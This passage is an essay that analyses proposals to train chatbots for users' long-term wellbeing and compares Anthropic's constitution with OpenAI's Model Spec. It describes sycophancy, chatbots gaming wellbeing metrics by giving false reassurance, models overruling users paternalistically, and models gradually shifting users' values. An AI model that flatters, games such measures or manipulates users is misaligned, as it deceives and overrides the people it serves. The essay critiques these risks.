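If approval after each answer is a poor proxy for wellbeing, companies could try to train models for wellbeing itself. Whether this helped would depend on how they measured wellbeing. A useful test is to imagine a chatbot talking to Nozick's contented man, who never finds out that his friends and family only pretend to admire and love him. The chatbot helps keep up the pretence by assuring him that all is well.

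Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at users' long-term wellbeing. A user could ask the model to act as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks along with her, or a coach who challenges her. Days or weeks later, the company would ask her about regret and progress towards her goals, and would use established questionnaires to measure her life satisfaction and five components of psychological flourishing.

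The deceived man would do very well on most of this, because he is satisfied with his life, feels loved and regrets nothing. Anderson and colleagues also include more accurate beliefs among the outcomes they care about, and he would fail on that if anyone checked. But checking would require someone who knew the truth about his marriage, which would be hard to reconcile with their promise to collect as little private information as possible. Their proposal to test the model separately for unjustified agreement is more promising, because a tester can invent a marriage and decide what is true about it. The tester can then see whether the chatbot gives false reassurance, and the man's contentment couldn't improve its score.

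Another difficulty is that many people who could use a chatbot that coaches them may choose one that flatters them, as Ibrahim's results suggest. But her participants chose after a few minutes of conversation. People often plan ahead to resist later temptations, for example by hiring a trainer, and might choose a demanding chatbot for the same reason.

Ruan and colleagues propose measuring flourishing in six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They would combine questionnaires with records such as sickness absence, volunteering and air quality. They define the Return on Flourishing as the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent on it. They also suggest training AI to maximise *α*Π + *β*F, where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and *α* and *β* are weights. As AI made goods more abundant, flourishing would dominate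 the sum.

A weighted sum lets a machine offset a loss in one dimension with a gain in another. Suppose the six dimensions count equally and a person scores 6 out of 10 on each. A machine that raises her emotional wellbeing to 10 and lets her relationships fall to 3 increases her average from 6 to about 6.2. One remedy is to multiply the six scores and take the sixth root, which lowers her result to about 5.8. Ruan and colleagues describe an existing benchmark that uses this kind of average to grade language models. They also propose rejecting a system if any important dimension falls below an agreed threshold or any group suffers an unacceptable loss.

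They also say that the Return on Flourishing should support human decisions, not be a score that an AI maximises by itself. This is sensible, but it fits poorly with their formula for training AI, which a company might adopt without the safeguards.

The safeguards wouldn't catch the deceived man, because none of his scores is low. The questionnaires would record satisfaction, belonging, trust and meaning, and the records would show him seeing his family every day. Ruan and colleagues list dozens of indicators, but none measures whether a person's beliefs about his life are true. They say the list can be extended, so someone could add one. A person who had given up her friends for a chatbot would be easier to catch, since the records could show her isolation even if she said she was content.

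*Positive Alignment*, whose contributors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes tracking people's mood and loneliness over long periods, along with their independence, skill and resilience. It also suggests measuring whether an AI helps someone finish a task in a way that teaches her to do it alone next time. This measure would expose a chatbot that makes people feel capable while they become dependent on it, because a tester could take the chatbot away and see how they manage. It would be little help in the case of the deceived man, who may be capable of running his life on false information.

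All three proposals could therefore reward contentment based on a lie, at least if companies relied mainly on what users report. A hedonist wouldn't consider this a fault, since the man feels as good as he says. Anyone who thinks he is missing something would need to judge the chatbot partly by whether it told the truth, regardless of the effect on his wellbeing score.

Training a model for wellbeing also gives it more reason to overrule people. A model trained only to win approval has no reason to insist on anything the user dislikes, but one trained to promote her long-term good may put its own judgement of that good above hers. *Positive Alignment* warns that such systems could hide their makers' values, push users towards a narrow set of ideals and present this as kindness. It distinguishes between a user who authorises an AI to hold her to her own goals and a company that sets those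 goals for her, and it opposes treating wellbeing as a single quantity to maximise. Anderson and colleagues would let users override the model or leave the mode at any time, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written down

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released a constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since May 2024. Both companies reject flattery in these documents, but they differ in how much they ask their models to care about wellbeing.

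Anthropic wants Claude to weigh people's long-term wellbeing as well as what they ask for. It writes that Claude should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is, and that people return to such a person because they add something to their lives, not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. For example, someone may want a piece of code without wanting to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while helping them find support elsewhere. Anthropic also considers moralising and paternalism disrespectful, and tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

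OpenAI relies more on limiting the model's goals. Under the Model Spec, the assistant may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions, and it may not steer users towards an agenda of its own. It can say that a request seems to conflict with the user's aims, but it should then accept the user's decision. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on real-world ties, which discourages responses that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. According to *Positive Alignment*, an update that December also told the model to love humanity and be warm.

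A model that followed either document would refuse to force happiness on anyone. Anthropic's approach gives Claude more reason to speak up when a contented user is harming herself, and so more chances to misjudge what is good for her. OpenAI's approach reduces that risk, but protects people less when they ask for something that is bad for them and no specific rule applies. Anthropic's test of reflective endorsement has a familiar weakness, since a model could pass it by gradually changing someone's values until she endorsed the result. Anthropic partly guards against this by warning Claude against any influence it would be uncomfortable disclosing.

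These documents state what the companies intend, but training may not achieve it. A 2026 Anthropic analysis of how people ask Claude for guidance, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, found that sycophancy was most common in conversations about relationships. In those conversations, the user is also likely to have told only one side of the story.

### People who can leave

Outside experiments, people choose to use these systems and can close them or switch to a competitor whenever they like, none of which the woman in the bed could do. Users can also complain publicly, which helped get the GPT-4o update withdrawn within days. Today's chatbots provide some evidence that machines trained on a sign of satisfaction will find easy ways to produce that sign, but almost no evidence that a machine could impose the result on people who refuse it.

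Leaving can still be painful. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model in August 2025, many users protested, some said they were grieving, and OpenAI soon restored the old model for paying customers. Ruan and colleagues recount a *New York Times* report about a woman in love with a ChatGPT companion that lost its memory of her about once a week, when their conversation grew too long. Each time, she cried with her friends as though after a break-up. Nobody had forced the companion on her, and if chatbots lead to anything like forced contentment, it is more likely to happen voluntarily, as Turchin and Denkenberger describe, with people repeatedly choosing a pleasure that leaves them worse off.

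None of these systems stimulated a brain. A chatbot can change only what people read, hear and see, which has so far been a weak way to make them happy. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice, but their wellbeing did not improve. In Ibrahim's trial, the flattering chatbot improved people's mood at the end of each conversation, but after three weeks their emotional wellbeing was no better than that of people whose chatbots had stayed neutral or argued with them.
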